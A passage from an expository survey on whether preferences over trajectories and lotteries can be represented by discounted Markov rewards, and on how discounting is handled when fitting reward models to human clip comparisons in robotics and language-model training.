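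The remaining conditions concern infinite streams. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that Koopmans never specified which streams the preferences had to cover, and that applying his axioms to all streams forces u to be bounded. For example, if u(x) = x and γ = 0.9, a stream that starts at 1 and doubles every period has discounted terms 1, 1.8, 3.24 and so on, so the sum is infinite.

They solve this by admitting only streams that meet two conditions. Each stream must be exactly as good as some constant stream, and its distant future must not matter much. More precisely, if a stream is better than receiving β forever, it must remain better when β replaces everything after some late enough date, and likewise if it is worse. A discounted sum represents the preferences if and only if these conditions hold along with completeness, transitivity, a mild form of continuity and the requirement that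 the first period matters. The discount factor is then unique.

This result doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Koopmans's streams can combine any consumption today with any consumption tomorrow, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that many combinations of steps are impossible in a Markov decision process. For example, a car cannot be on the motorway at one step and in its garage at the next. Most work of this kind also assumes that outcomes are certain, so Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts instead from choices under uncertainty. Economists have also dealt with uncertainty. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to uncertain outcomes, and Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Choquet expected utility across time without lotteries*, derived discounted expected utility from a strong form of stationarity.

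### Choices under chance

An agent maximises expected return, so a full match also has to cover gambles. A lottery yields different trajectories with known probabilities, and pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery with probability p of A and 1 − p of C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern characterised rational preferences over lotteries with four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The others are:

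- **Independence:** A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0 and below 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change the order.
- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes the person indifferent between B and the lottery pA + (1 − p)C. (This differs from Debreu's continuity, which concerns small changes to the trajectories themselves.)

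Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

A person's choices between lotteries thus show how much better one trajectory is than another, as well as which is better. In the earlier driving example, rankings alone could not show whether a crash was worth more or less than −90. If a safe drive is worth 10 and staying parked is worth 0, the person's choices between lotteries can settle this. For example, if they are indifferent between staying parked and a drive with a 10% risk of crashing, then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × u(crash) = 0, so the crash is worth −90.

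Continuity also excludes infinite penalties. Suppose a doctor would not accept any risk of a patient's death, however small, in exchange for a better recovery. Then no probability of death makes a gamble between full recovery and death exactly as good as a guaranteed partial recovery. The designer who wanted to give a patient's death a reward of minus infinity had such preferences, and no finite reward represents them exactly.

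If preferences satisfy the four axioms, some kind of reward is easy to find. Bowling and colleagues define the reward of a step as the increase in utility it brings, u(history with the step) − u(history without it). These increases add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. But each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent may have to remember its entire past to know what a step is worth. Making the reward Markov requires a further axiom.

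### The extra axiom

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add memorylessness. Let τ·L stand for a trajectory τ followed by a lottery L over what comes next. For any τ, and any lotteries L and M that start where τ ends,

τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M

This resembles stationarity, but with lotteries and with only those continuations that are possible after τ. The proof that it leads to Markov rewards is short:

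1. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, there is a utility function u. Choose its zero point so that the empty trajectory has utility 0.
2. Fix a single step t. Memorylessness means that u(t·L) and u(L) rank all lotteries L that can follow t in the same order.
3. Two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in zero point and unit. There must therefore be a number r(t) and a positive number m(t) with u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L).
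4. Applying this to each step in turn gives u(τ) = r(t₀) + m(t₀)r(t₁) + m(t₀)m(t₁)r(t₂) + …

Each step therefore has two numbers, a reward and a multiplier for everything after it. The usual discounted return is the special case in which every step has the same multiplier, γ.

When multipliers vary between steps, a better opening followed by a better continuation can be worth less than a worse opening followed by a worse continuation. Suppose opening P has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, while opening Q has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. P is better on its own, but P followed by a continuation worth 4 is worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, while Q followed by a continuation worth 3.5 is worth 1 + 1 × 3.5 = 4.5.

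A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out. It allows a different opening to replace a shared one without changing the preference, even when the trajectories are only part of a larger lottery. Every multiplier must then be 1, which gives an undiscounted sum. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider people who care only about where a trajectory starts and ends, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating. The utility of a trajectory is then φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ of states.

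Pitis had reached a similar formula in a different way three years earlier. He objects to having people compare trajectories, because a trajectory shows only what happened. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and nothing is coming, it is unclear whether a person should judge the harmless outcome or the reckless choice. In his framework, people instead compare prospects, each consisting of a start state and a policy to follow from there. This removes the ambiguity, but he admits that people have no obvious way to express such preferences in practice.

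His key axiom is dynamic consistency: a person who prefers one plan to another just before the agent takes an action must still prefer it just after. Other axioms require that actions in states the agent never reaches make no difference, and that the distant future eventually stops mattering. The result is

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(s′, Π)

where Π is the policy the agent follows after action a, and s′ is the next state. The proof relies on the same uniqueness of utility as step 3 above.

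Pitis gives an example of preferences that satisfy all of his axioms but that no constant γ below 1 can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and it can jump down a level but never climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and four routes that involve jumping down are also assigned utilities. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the high path and the four jumping routes give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

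He also proves that, for any γ below 1, some ordinary reward function reproduces the utility of the best policy exactly, but it can rank policies that are not optimal in the wrong order. An engineer who already knows the best policy can accept this. However, people mostly compare the behaviour of agents that are still learning, and this order is exactly what they are judging.

In Pitis's formula, Γ can be greater than 1 for some steps. Epstein had excluded this by assuming that every conceivable trajectory has a bounded utility. Repeatedly placing a step with Γ = 1.1 in front of a trajectory could make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that many conceivable trajectories are impossible, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening move over and over, and that demanding a utility for them makes no sense.

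Bowling and colleagues return to trajectories and write the discount into the axiom itself. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting a step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. Stated as a choice between lotteries, it is

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

When γ(t) = 1, the axiom describes a coin toss between A and B in which the step t comes before one of them. The person must be indifferent to whether t delays the better or the worse of the two. If B is the empty trajectory, with utility 0, the axiom becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of t alone. If γ(t) = 0, nothing after the step counts, as at the end of a game. Memorylessness rules this out because its multipliers are always positive.

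| Source | What the person compares | Main extra axiom | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Lotteries over prospects | Dynamic consistency | Reward plus Γ(s, a) times the expected rest; Γ is positive and can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Reward plus m(t) times the rest; m is positive |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Additivity | Plain sum of rewards |
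| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward plus γ(t) times the rest; γ(t) is between 0 and 1 |

An ordinary discounted return requires the last axiom to hold with the same γ at every step. The axioms alone don't justify a constant discount, and recent algorithms use alternatives. *AdaGamma* (2026) makes the discount depend on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discounting with attitudes to risk.

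Bowling and colleagues have also formalised their theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and they give an algorithm for computing r and γ from preferences. The algorithm sorts all one-step trajectories and those that repeat a step once, then finds their utilities by searching for the lottery probabilities at which the person becomes indifferent. If a step has a utility of 10 and doing it twice has a utility of 19, then γ for that step is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. The person must be able to answer precise questions about lotteries, whereas most preference-based methods only require them to choose the better of two clips.

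### A preference that no return can represent

Preferences can be complete, transitive and entirely sensible and still fit no discounted return. Suppose a security robot has time for two checks. Action a checks the front door and action b checks the back door, and the task has only one state. The owner wants the robot to check both doors in either order, so they prefer both ab and ba to both aa and bb. The four returns are

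- G(ab) = r(a) + γr(b)
- G(ba) = r(b) + γr(a)
- G(aa) = (1 + γ)r(a)
- G(bb) = (1 + γ)r(b)

The returns of ab and ba add up to (1 + γ)(r(a) + r(b)), and so do the returns of aa and bb. But if ab and ba each had a higher return than both aa and bb, the first sum would be higher than the second. So no combination of Markov reward and γ can match the owner's preferences.

Giving each action its own discount doesn't help either. If the owner prefers ab to aa, memorylessness requires that b be better than a, because the two trajectories share their first step. If the owner also prefers ba to bb, the same reasoning requires that a be better than b, which contradicts the first requirement. A check is valuable because the robot hasn't already made it, and a Markov reward can't depend on whether it has.

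Fitting a Bradley-Terry model would not clearly reveal the problem. If the owner answers all four comparisons between a mixed and a repeated sequence, the best fit is r(a) = r(b), because raising either reward improves two predictions and makes the other two worse by at least as much. The fitted model then gives every answer a probability of 50%, with a cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, so the fit doesn't distinguish an owner who never contradicts themselves from one who answers at random.

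In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues use a version with two states, in which the agent acts once in state s₀ and once in state s₁. The desired trajectories use each of two actions once, and the undesired ones repeat an action. Each action can have a different reward in each state, so there are four rewards to choose instead of two. But together, the two desired trajectories still contain the same four state-action pairs, at the same times, as the two undesired ones. The returns of each pair of trajectories therefore add up to the same total, so the desired trajectories can't both have higher returns than the undesired ones. This proves that some orderings of trajectories have no Markov reward, and the example holds for any γ or transition rule.

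The same paper proves similar results for tasks that specify which policies are acceptable, or how policies rank. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which. A Markov reward cannot make the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all the others, because it cannot make the best direction in one cell depend on the agent's choice in another.

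### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. For orderings of trajectories, it works as follows:

1. Treat the reward of each state-action pair as an unknown, and fix γ.
2. Write the return of each trajectory as a weighted sum of these unknowns, where a pair that occurs at step t has weight γᵗ.
3. For each preference, require the return of the better trajectory to exceed that of the worse one by at least a margin ε. For each indifference, require the two returns to be equal.
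4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need limits, since doubling all of them would otherwise double ε.)
5. If the largest possible ε is greater than zero, the rewards reproduce the ordering. If not, no Markov reward does so for this γ.

For the security robot, the preference for ab over bb requires r(a) − r(b) ≥ ε, and the preference for ba over aa requires r(b) − r(a) ≥ ε. Adding the two gives 0 ≥ 2ε, which is impossible for positive ε, so the algorithm outputs that no reward exists.

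These are the same linear constraints that early preference-based methods used to learn weights, with one feature for each state-action pair. A finite set of strict preferences fits some Markov reward if and only if no weighted combination of the comparisons gives the preferred and rejected trajectories identical discounted totals for every state-action pair. For example, ab and ba together have the same totals as aa and bb together.

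The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can take any value. If they must come from a fixed finite set, a variant of the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. Because γ is an input, someone who doesn't know the right discount has to repeat the test for different values. The test also requires a perfect match, so one mistaken answer can be enough to fail it. This makes it better suited to a designer's considered ranking than to thousands of quick judgments.

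Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by generating random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially built examples. The results don't show how often failures affect real goals, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random.

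### Replies

Bowling and colleagues argue that each counterexample violates a condition of their theorem. The security robot's task violates temporal γ-indifference. In another example, the sole acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical behaviour, so a person who judges outcomes has no reason to prefer one to the other.

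This second diagnosis is convincing, since comparisons of trajectories could never reveal such a preference. For the security robot, the problem is the description of the state, and the broken axiom is not evidence that the owner is unreasonable. If the state recorded which doors the robot had already checked, a reward of 1 for each newly checked door would match the owner's preferences. In preference-based learning, however, engineers usually decide what the state contains before anyone compares trajectories, and they may not know what the person will care about.

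Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the answer also depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is only to make an agent follow a particular policy that picks a definite action in each state, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other always works. Markov rewards can fail when they also have to rank the alternatives.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on scalar rewards, which are single numbers, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that encoding a goal as a reward rules out outcomes that are incomparable or have no common measure. According to Bowling and colleagues, Miura proved in 2022 that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more tasks than scalar ones, but the additional tasks violate at least one of the axioms.

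A goal that constrains an average can violate independence. Suppose a delivery drone should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its average energy balance, gains minus use, at zero or above. Plan X delivers 1 parcel with a balance of 0, and plan Y delivers 2 parcels with a balance of −1, so X is better because Y violates the constraint. Now mix each plan half and half with plan C, which only recharges and has a balance of +1. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one with Y is better because it delivers 1 parcel on average while the one with X delivers 0.5. Independence requires the mixture with X to be better, since X is better than Y.

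Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same type to show that their theorem doesn't cover constrained goals. They add that such goals make a person's judgement of what to do next depend on things that could have happened but didn't. Whether the drone may fly Y, for example, depends on whether a coin toss could have sent it to recharge instead. That is strange in a plan for one drone, but perhaps not in a rule for a whole fleet, where the operator has to pay for the average.

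A more basic objection is that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as decades of psychology experiments have shown. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem covers only goals that a person can express rationally. This defends the theorem but offers little help to an algorithm that must infer the goal from people's comparisons of short clips, because those comparisons are human behaviour.

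## Should the comparison itself be discounted?

Most papers define the return with a discount, then drop the discount when they score the clips that a person compares. Wirth and colleagues include γ in their formula for the utility of a trajectory, but report that every method in their survey sets it to 1. They explain that the expert "should not need to consider the effects of decay", and add that setting γ to 1 is not a major problem because all the trajectories are finite.

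Finite length removes one reason to discount, but the choice of γ can still change the ranking. The remark about decay reflects a wish to spare experts some effort, not a finding about how they judge.

Christiano and colleagues were more cautious about leaving out the discount. They wrote that this could mean modelling a person who doesn't care when things happen within a clip, and that an algorithm could reasonably infer the person's discount instead. They still trained their agents with a discount, at γ = 0.995 for the simulated robots and 0.99 for Atari, so the agents maximised a discounted sum of a reward learned from undiscounted comparisons.

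This combination is still common. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) discounts the agent's return but not the Bradley-Terry score, and *UBP2* (2026) also scores segments with a plain sum. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) uses the same symbol for the plain sum that explains the preferences and the discounted sum that the drone maximises, although the two are generally equal only at γ = 1. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the compared score as "cumulative discounted reward", but its model sums single-step features and its formulas show no discount.

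An exception is *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* by Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), who asked for 350 human comparisons of simulated off-road drives and scored each clip with a discounted sum. They list a single value, γ = 0.9, and use the same symbol in the agent's objective. With a discount this steep, the last step of a 50-step clip would count about half a percent as much as the first, so the end of the drive would barely affect its score. Adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but the versions they compared differ in their loss functions and not in γ, so it is unclear whether the discount helped.

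### When the person and the agent disagree

Suppose a person doesn't discount, and an agent discounts with γ = 0.99. A reward of 2 at step 100 is weighted by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it is worth about 0.73 to the agent. The agent will take a reward of 1 now instead, while the person would rather wait for the 2. They disagree even if the learned reward function is perfect. The agent would wait up to 68 steps for the larger reward, or up to 138 steps with γ = 0.995.

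Often the discount makes no difference. Take two trajectories of equal length, and let Dₜ be the first one's lead in total reward after step t. If the last step is T, the difference between their discounted returns is

(1 − γ)(D₀ + γD₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹D_{T−1}) + γᵀD_T

If the first trajectory is never behind and finishes ahead, then no term is negative and the last is positive, so its discounted total is higher for every γ above 0. A robot that runs faster than another throughout is always ahead, so discounting usually doesn't change the result when comparing steady movement. The choice of γ matters when good behaviour earns less reward at first, as when a robot must fetch a tool before it can start work.

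Discounting the comparison also matters less when clips are short. Christiano and colleagues' Atari clips had 25 steps, so a discount factor of 0.99 would have given the last step 79% of the weight of the first. Their robot clips had 15 to 60 steps, and a factor of 0.995 would have given the last step between 93% and 74%. If one Atari clip has a single reward at its start and another has a single reward at its end, discounting reverses their order only when the later reward is larger by less than about 27%. Adding the agent's discount to the comparisons would probably have changed the learned reward very little.

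But this only protects the reward model's fit to the raters' comparisons. The agent then uses the reward over much longer stretches, where it weighs a reward now against one at step 100. Raters who saw only 25 steps at a time never compared rewards that far apart.

If every episode has the same finite length, the undiscounted return is finite, so a more direct solution is to train the agent with γ = 1 to maximise the same sum used to explain the comparisons. This is less simple for tasks that never end, because a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues faced this problem because they hid the end of each Atari game from the agent, which in effect turned the game into one endless episode.

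There is also the practical obstacle that deep reinforcement learning algorithms need a lower discount factor than the task's true one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, but expect the weakness to be temporary.

It may seem simpler to leave the agent alone and put its γ into the comparisons. But this can make consistent answers impossible to fit. Suppose a delivery is worth 2 and a pickup is worth 1.5 to a person who doesn't discount. The person gives three answers:

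- They prefer a delivery at step 100 to a pickup now. With γ = 0.99, this requires the reward for a delivery to be more than 2.73 times the reward for a pickup.
- They prefer pickups at steps 0 and 1 to a single delivery at step 0. This requires the reward for a delivery to be less than 1.99 times the reward for a pickup.
- They prefer either event to nothing, so both rewards must be positive.

No two rewards meet all three requirements, although rewards of 2 and 1.5 fit every answer at γ = 1. The contradiction comes entirely from assuming a discount that the person doesn't apply.

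Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best if the algorithm uses the person's discount both to fit the reward and to train the policy. If it uses another value, it will still search for a reward that explains the person's answers, but it may no longer be able to recover the policies that are best for the person. They call this guidance speculative because research on learning from preferences "currently lacks a rigorous treatment of discounting".

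### Where the clock starts

Discounting a clip also requires choosing which moment counts as step 0. A full trajectory begins at a start state, so the choice is obvious. For a clip from the middle of an episode, step 0 could be the first step of the clip or the first step of the episode. It could also be the clip's last step, with time counted backwards so that recent events matter most.

The table applies each clock to the earlier clips A (rewards 0, 0, 10) and B (rewards 6, 0, 0), with γ = 0.7. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the person picks A.

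| Clock | Weights of the three steps | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 6 | 98% |
| From the start of the clip | 1, 0.7, 0.49 | 4.9 | 6 | 25% |
| From the start of the episode, five steps earlier | 0.17, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 45% |
| Back from the end of the clip | 0.49, 0.7, 1 | 10 | 2.94 | 99.9% |

Knox and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues both discount from the start of the clip, so the weight of an event depends on where the algorithm cut the trajectory. With γ = 0.9, a near miss has a weight of 1 if it opens the clip, but 0.12 if the clip begins 20 steps earlier. The scores of consecutive clips also no longer add up to the score of the whole trajectory, because each later clip's score must also be discounted for the time before it. This matters less for Nayak and colleagues, because the clips in a pair share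 a start and a goal. It would matter more in a method like *UBP2*, which draws segments from anywhere in a trajectory.

Discounting from the start of the episode keeps the scores additive but shrinks the scores of later clips. Suppose two clips look identical and each has a reward of 1 on its first step, but one opens the episode and the other begins at step 200. With γ = 0.99, their scores are 1 and 0.13, so the model predicts that people will choose the earlier clip 70% of the time. This is implausible, since raters often can't tell how far into an episode a clip begins.

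If both clips begin at the same step, a constant discount ranks them in the same order on either clock, as stationarity requires. The choice of clock changes only the predicted error rate, as the second and third rows of the table show.

With γ = 1, a trajectory's score is the same whichever clock we use to measure time. This is a better argument for the convention than sparing experts from thinking about decay.

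### Can γ be learned from comparisons?

An algorithm could also treat γ as unknown and fit it together with the reward. In the discounted version of the Bradley-Terry model that Knox and colleagues give, the score of a segment σ with n steps is Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, counted from its first step. If n = 1, the score is r₀, since γ⁰ = 1. The model therefore predicts the same preferences for every γ, so one-step segments can't be used to estimate it. Knox and colleagues treat the best-known uses of human preferences to train language models as comparisons of one-step segments. The choice of γ still matters when a policy is optimized for the learned reward, because different values can make different policies optimal.

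Two steps are enough in principle. Suppose that steps x and y can each come first or second, as in a task with a single state. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice) equal the difference between the two scores. This gives

- for xy over yx: (1 − γ)(r(x) − r(y))
- for xx over yy: (1 + γ)(r(x) − r(y))

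Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the unknown rewards. If the ratio is q, then γ = (1 − q)/(1 + q).

Detecting discounting from people's choices takes a lot of data. If r(x) − r(y) = 1 and γ = 0.9, people choose xx over yy 87% of the time but xy over yx only 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing 52.5% from an even split at two standard errors takes about 1,600 answers comparing xy with yx. With γ = 0.99, people choose xy 50.25% of the time, and distinguishing that from an even split takes about 160,000 answers.

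Longer clips make discounting easier to detect. If x and y are 24 steps apart in a 25-step clip and everything else is equal, then at γ = 0.99 people prefer to have x first about 55% of the time, which takes about 350 answers to detect. But longer clips also take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in a short clip, and that for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length. They tried to use the shortest clips in that linear range, which is sensible for learning a reward but bad for learning γ.

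The estimate also depends on the assumption that raters discount from the start of the clip. If they remember the end best, they will tend to choose yx over xy when x is the better step. The ratio q is then negative, and the formula gives a γ above 1. An algorithm that only allows γ up to 1 would probably return 1, which would hide the effect.

Knox and colleagues also propose a score that does depend on γ for a single step. It is the regret of a segment, the amount by which its choices fall short of optimal ones:

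regret(σ) = −Σₜ γᵗ A\*(sₜ, aₜ)

Here A\* is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. If chance plays no part in what follows each action, this equals

V\*(s₀) − (Σₜ γᵗ rₜ + γⁿ V\*(sₙ))

where V\*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s. Both A\* and V\* look ahead beyond the segment, and both depend on γ.

For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait one step and then get 1.5. A person who judges one-step clips by the reward inside them will prefer taking to waiting, 1 to 0, whatever γ is. A person who judges by regret will prefer waiting if 1.5γ > 1, so a preference for the waiting clip implies a γ above about 0.67. This inference requires that the rewards are known and that the person does judge by regret. When the reward is also unknown, Knox and colleagues prove only that unlimited data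 identifies some pair of reward and discount with the same optimal policies as the person's pair, though the discount itself may differ from the person's.

The closest work on estimating a discount uses people's actions. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) fits a client's discount factor and utility function together by finding the values that make the client's observed decisions most likely. It keeps the client's discount factor separate from the one the algorithm uses to weight its data, while papers on preferences that use one γ for everything do not make this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) takes the reward as given and uses the times when a person switches actions. The old action must have been worth more to them just before the switch and the new one just after it, which narrows down how they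 discount.

Nobody appears to have fitted γ to human comparisons of clips, nine years after Christiano and colleagues suggested inferring the person's discount.

### How people weight time

A constant γ may not describe how people discount. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of fixing any γ below 1 in advance because, they say, psychologists and economists have firmly established that people don't usually discount exponentially. They make an exception for people trained in exponential discounting, as in some financial work.

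A popular alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at time t a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that humans and animals discount this way. With k = 0.01, the weight falls by about 1% over the first step, as it does with exponential discounting at γ = 0.99. But at step 100 the hyperbolic weight is 50% and the exponential weight is 37%, and at step 1,000 they are 9% and 0.004%. A person with k = 0.01 is therefore indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 at step 100.

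When the clock starts matters more under hyperbolic discounting, because moving the start can change which of two clips scores higher. With k = 1, clip A scores 10/3 and clip B scores 6, so B wins. If the clock starts 200 steps earlier, A scores 10/203 and B scores 6/201, so A wins. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) points out that an agent maximising an ordinary discounted sum never reverses its preferences in this way. In the paper's grid world, a simulated planner with hyperbolic discounting foresees that a small reward near its route will tempt it, so it takes a longer and more dangerous path to a larger one. An algorithm that assumes a constant discount could easily infer, wrongly, from this detour that the planner dislikes the small reward.

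A preference model could include hyperbolic discounting without much new machinery, because a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ

Fedus and colleagues built an agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting with standard learning methods. Knox and colleagues think interpreting human comparisons is a strong candidate for this kind of approximation.

However, this evidence is about people choosing between rewards still to come. By the time a rater answers, everything in the clip has already happened, so memory may matter more than impatience. The two can pull in opposite directions, and researchers have used the word "myopic" for both. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a myopic simulated human plans with a lower γ, or looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and so gives more weight to early rewards. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a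 benchmark for preference-based methods, instead built a myopic simulated teacher that gives more weight to late ones. It scores a clip of H steps as

Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), for t = 1 to H, with γ = 0.9

In a 25-step clip, the last step has a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 0.08. Ordinary discounting at the same γ would swap these two weights.

Lee and colleagues reason that a person may remember the end of a clip better, but they report no measurements of this and say their simulated teachers need not match real people exactly. They tested *PEBBLE* and a version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods fit an undiscounted sum of rewards regardless of the teacher. The failures they single out came from teachers that made random mistakes or chose noisily, not from the myopic one. This may be because all four tasks give reward at nearly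 every step, so the clip with the better ending is often better throughout. *RIME* (2024) uses the same teachers, including the myopic one.

Many other experiments cannot test the convention. Ni and colleagues, for instance, generated their answers with a script that always picks the segment with more reward from the environment. An undiscounted model fits well because the answers came from an undiscounted rule.

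Even Christiano and colleagues' human answers are poor evidence on timing, because the instructions partly determined how raters treated it. For Reacher, a robot arm that must stay close to a target, raters were told that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance, regardless of which came first. An undiscounted reward of minus the squared distance gives the same ranking, since distances of 0 and 2, in either order, add up to −4, while two steps at distance 1 add up to −2. Raters who followed this rule would have seemed indifferent to timing whatever their own preferences.

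A better test would show raters the same events in opposite orders, with no instructions about timing. If they split evenly, a plain sum is adequate. If they favour clips that begin well, a discount from the start is reasonable, and if they favour clips that end well, the usual discount gives more weight to the wrong end of the clip. Until someone measures this, γ = 1 is the safest default for clips of a second or two. For longer clips, learning a separate weight for each part would be better than reusing the agent's γ, which engineers often choose to keep training stable rather than to describe anyone's judgement.

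## How is the model applied to robots and language models?

In robotics, people still compare short clips, and an algorithm models their answers by adding up rewards over the steps. Language-model training keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but usually counts a whole answer as one step, so there is nothing to add up or discount. Sums over steps reappear when a model holds a conversation or works through a task with tools.

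| Use | Items compared | One step | Score of each item | Discount in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobatic drone | 1.25-second clips | One flight command | Plain sum | 0.995 |
| Off-road navigation | Clips of a drive | One steering and speed command | Sum with γ = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chat model with a reward model | Whole answers | The answer when comparing, a token when training | One number | Usually none |
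| Direct Preference Optimization | Whole answers | One token | Plain sum of log-probability ratios | No separate policy training |
| Agent with tools | Whole attempts | One turn or one token | Often one number at the end | Sometimes, by turn |

### Robots

To teach a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops, Merk and colleagues showed one person 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and collected 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The real drone receives 50 commands a second, and at that rate a clip has about 62 steps.

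Five networks each predict a reward for every step. The method treats a step's reward as a normal distribution, with the mean and standard deviation of the five predictions, and assumes that the steps are independent. The means and variances then add up over the clip to μ and σ², and the predicted preference is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

This is the probit model described earlier, except that disagreement between the networks sets the scale. Training pushes the average standard deviation of a step's reward towards 0.05, which gives about 0.39 for the total over a 62-step clip. A clip whose total reward is higher by 1 then has a 96% chance of being preferred.

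The 96% figure assumes that a network's errors at different steps are independent. If a network that overestimates the reward at one step does so throughout the clip, the standard deviations add up instead of the variances, and the figure drops to 59%. The formula also treats the networks' uncertainty as the person's inconsistency, so if all five networks gave identical estimates, it would predict that the person never makes a mistake.

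To measure performance, Merk and colleagues computed 1,000 answers from a hand-written reward. The resulting policies averaged 382 on that reward, or 88.4% of the score of agents trained directly on it. A standard preference-based method reached 55.2%. Each average comes from three runs, with standard deviations between 81 and 191. One intermediate version of the new method scored below the standard one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

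Excluding ties, the human answers agreed with the hand-written reward on only 60.7% of pairs, although the same person had designed that reward. Merk and colleagues attribute this to people judging a manoeuvre as a whole, by qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to express as Markov rewards. But their learned reward is Markov too. Its input includes the previous command, so it can penalise jerky control, but it cannot compare how long successive loops took. Some of the disagreement may also come from the person's own inconsistency, which the experiment did not measure.

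The policy trained on human answers flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, as did the policies trained in other ways. A vertical figure-eight better demonstrates what comparisons add, because the drone learned it from human answers without a hand-written reward.

The off-road study by Nayak and colleagues shows why a good fit to the comparisons may not be enough. The person chose between clips and ticked reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and the network learned to predict those reasons. Another version of the training penalised large rewards and sudden changes in reward between consecutive steps.

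The table gives results when the learned reward was weighted 0.2 alongside the task's own reward. The last column shows how three annotators compared matched runs without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Reward trained on | Runs that reached the goal | Runs the annotators preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and smoothing | 81.7% | 81.8% |
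| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

With comparisons alone, the learned reward did no better than the task's own reward, which gave a success rate of 67.5%. Smoothing helped at least as much as the reasons did, although it contains no information about the person. This is probably because comparisons constrain only the total reward for each clip. A reward that puts all of it on one odd step can fit the answers as well as one that spreads it sensibly, but the agent has to learn from individual steps.

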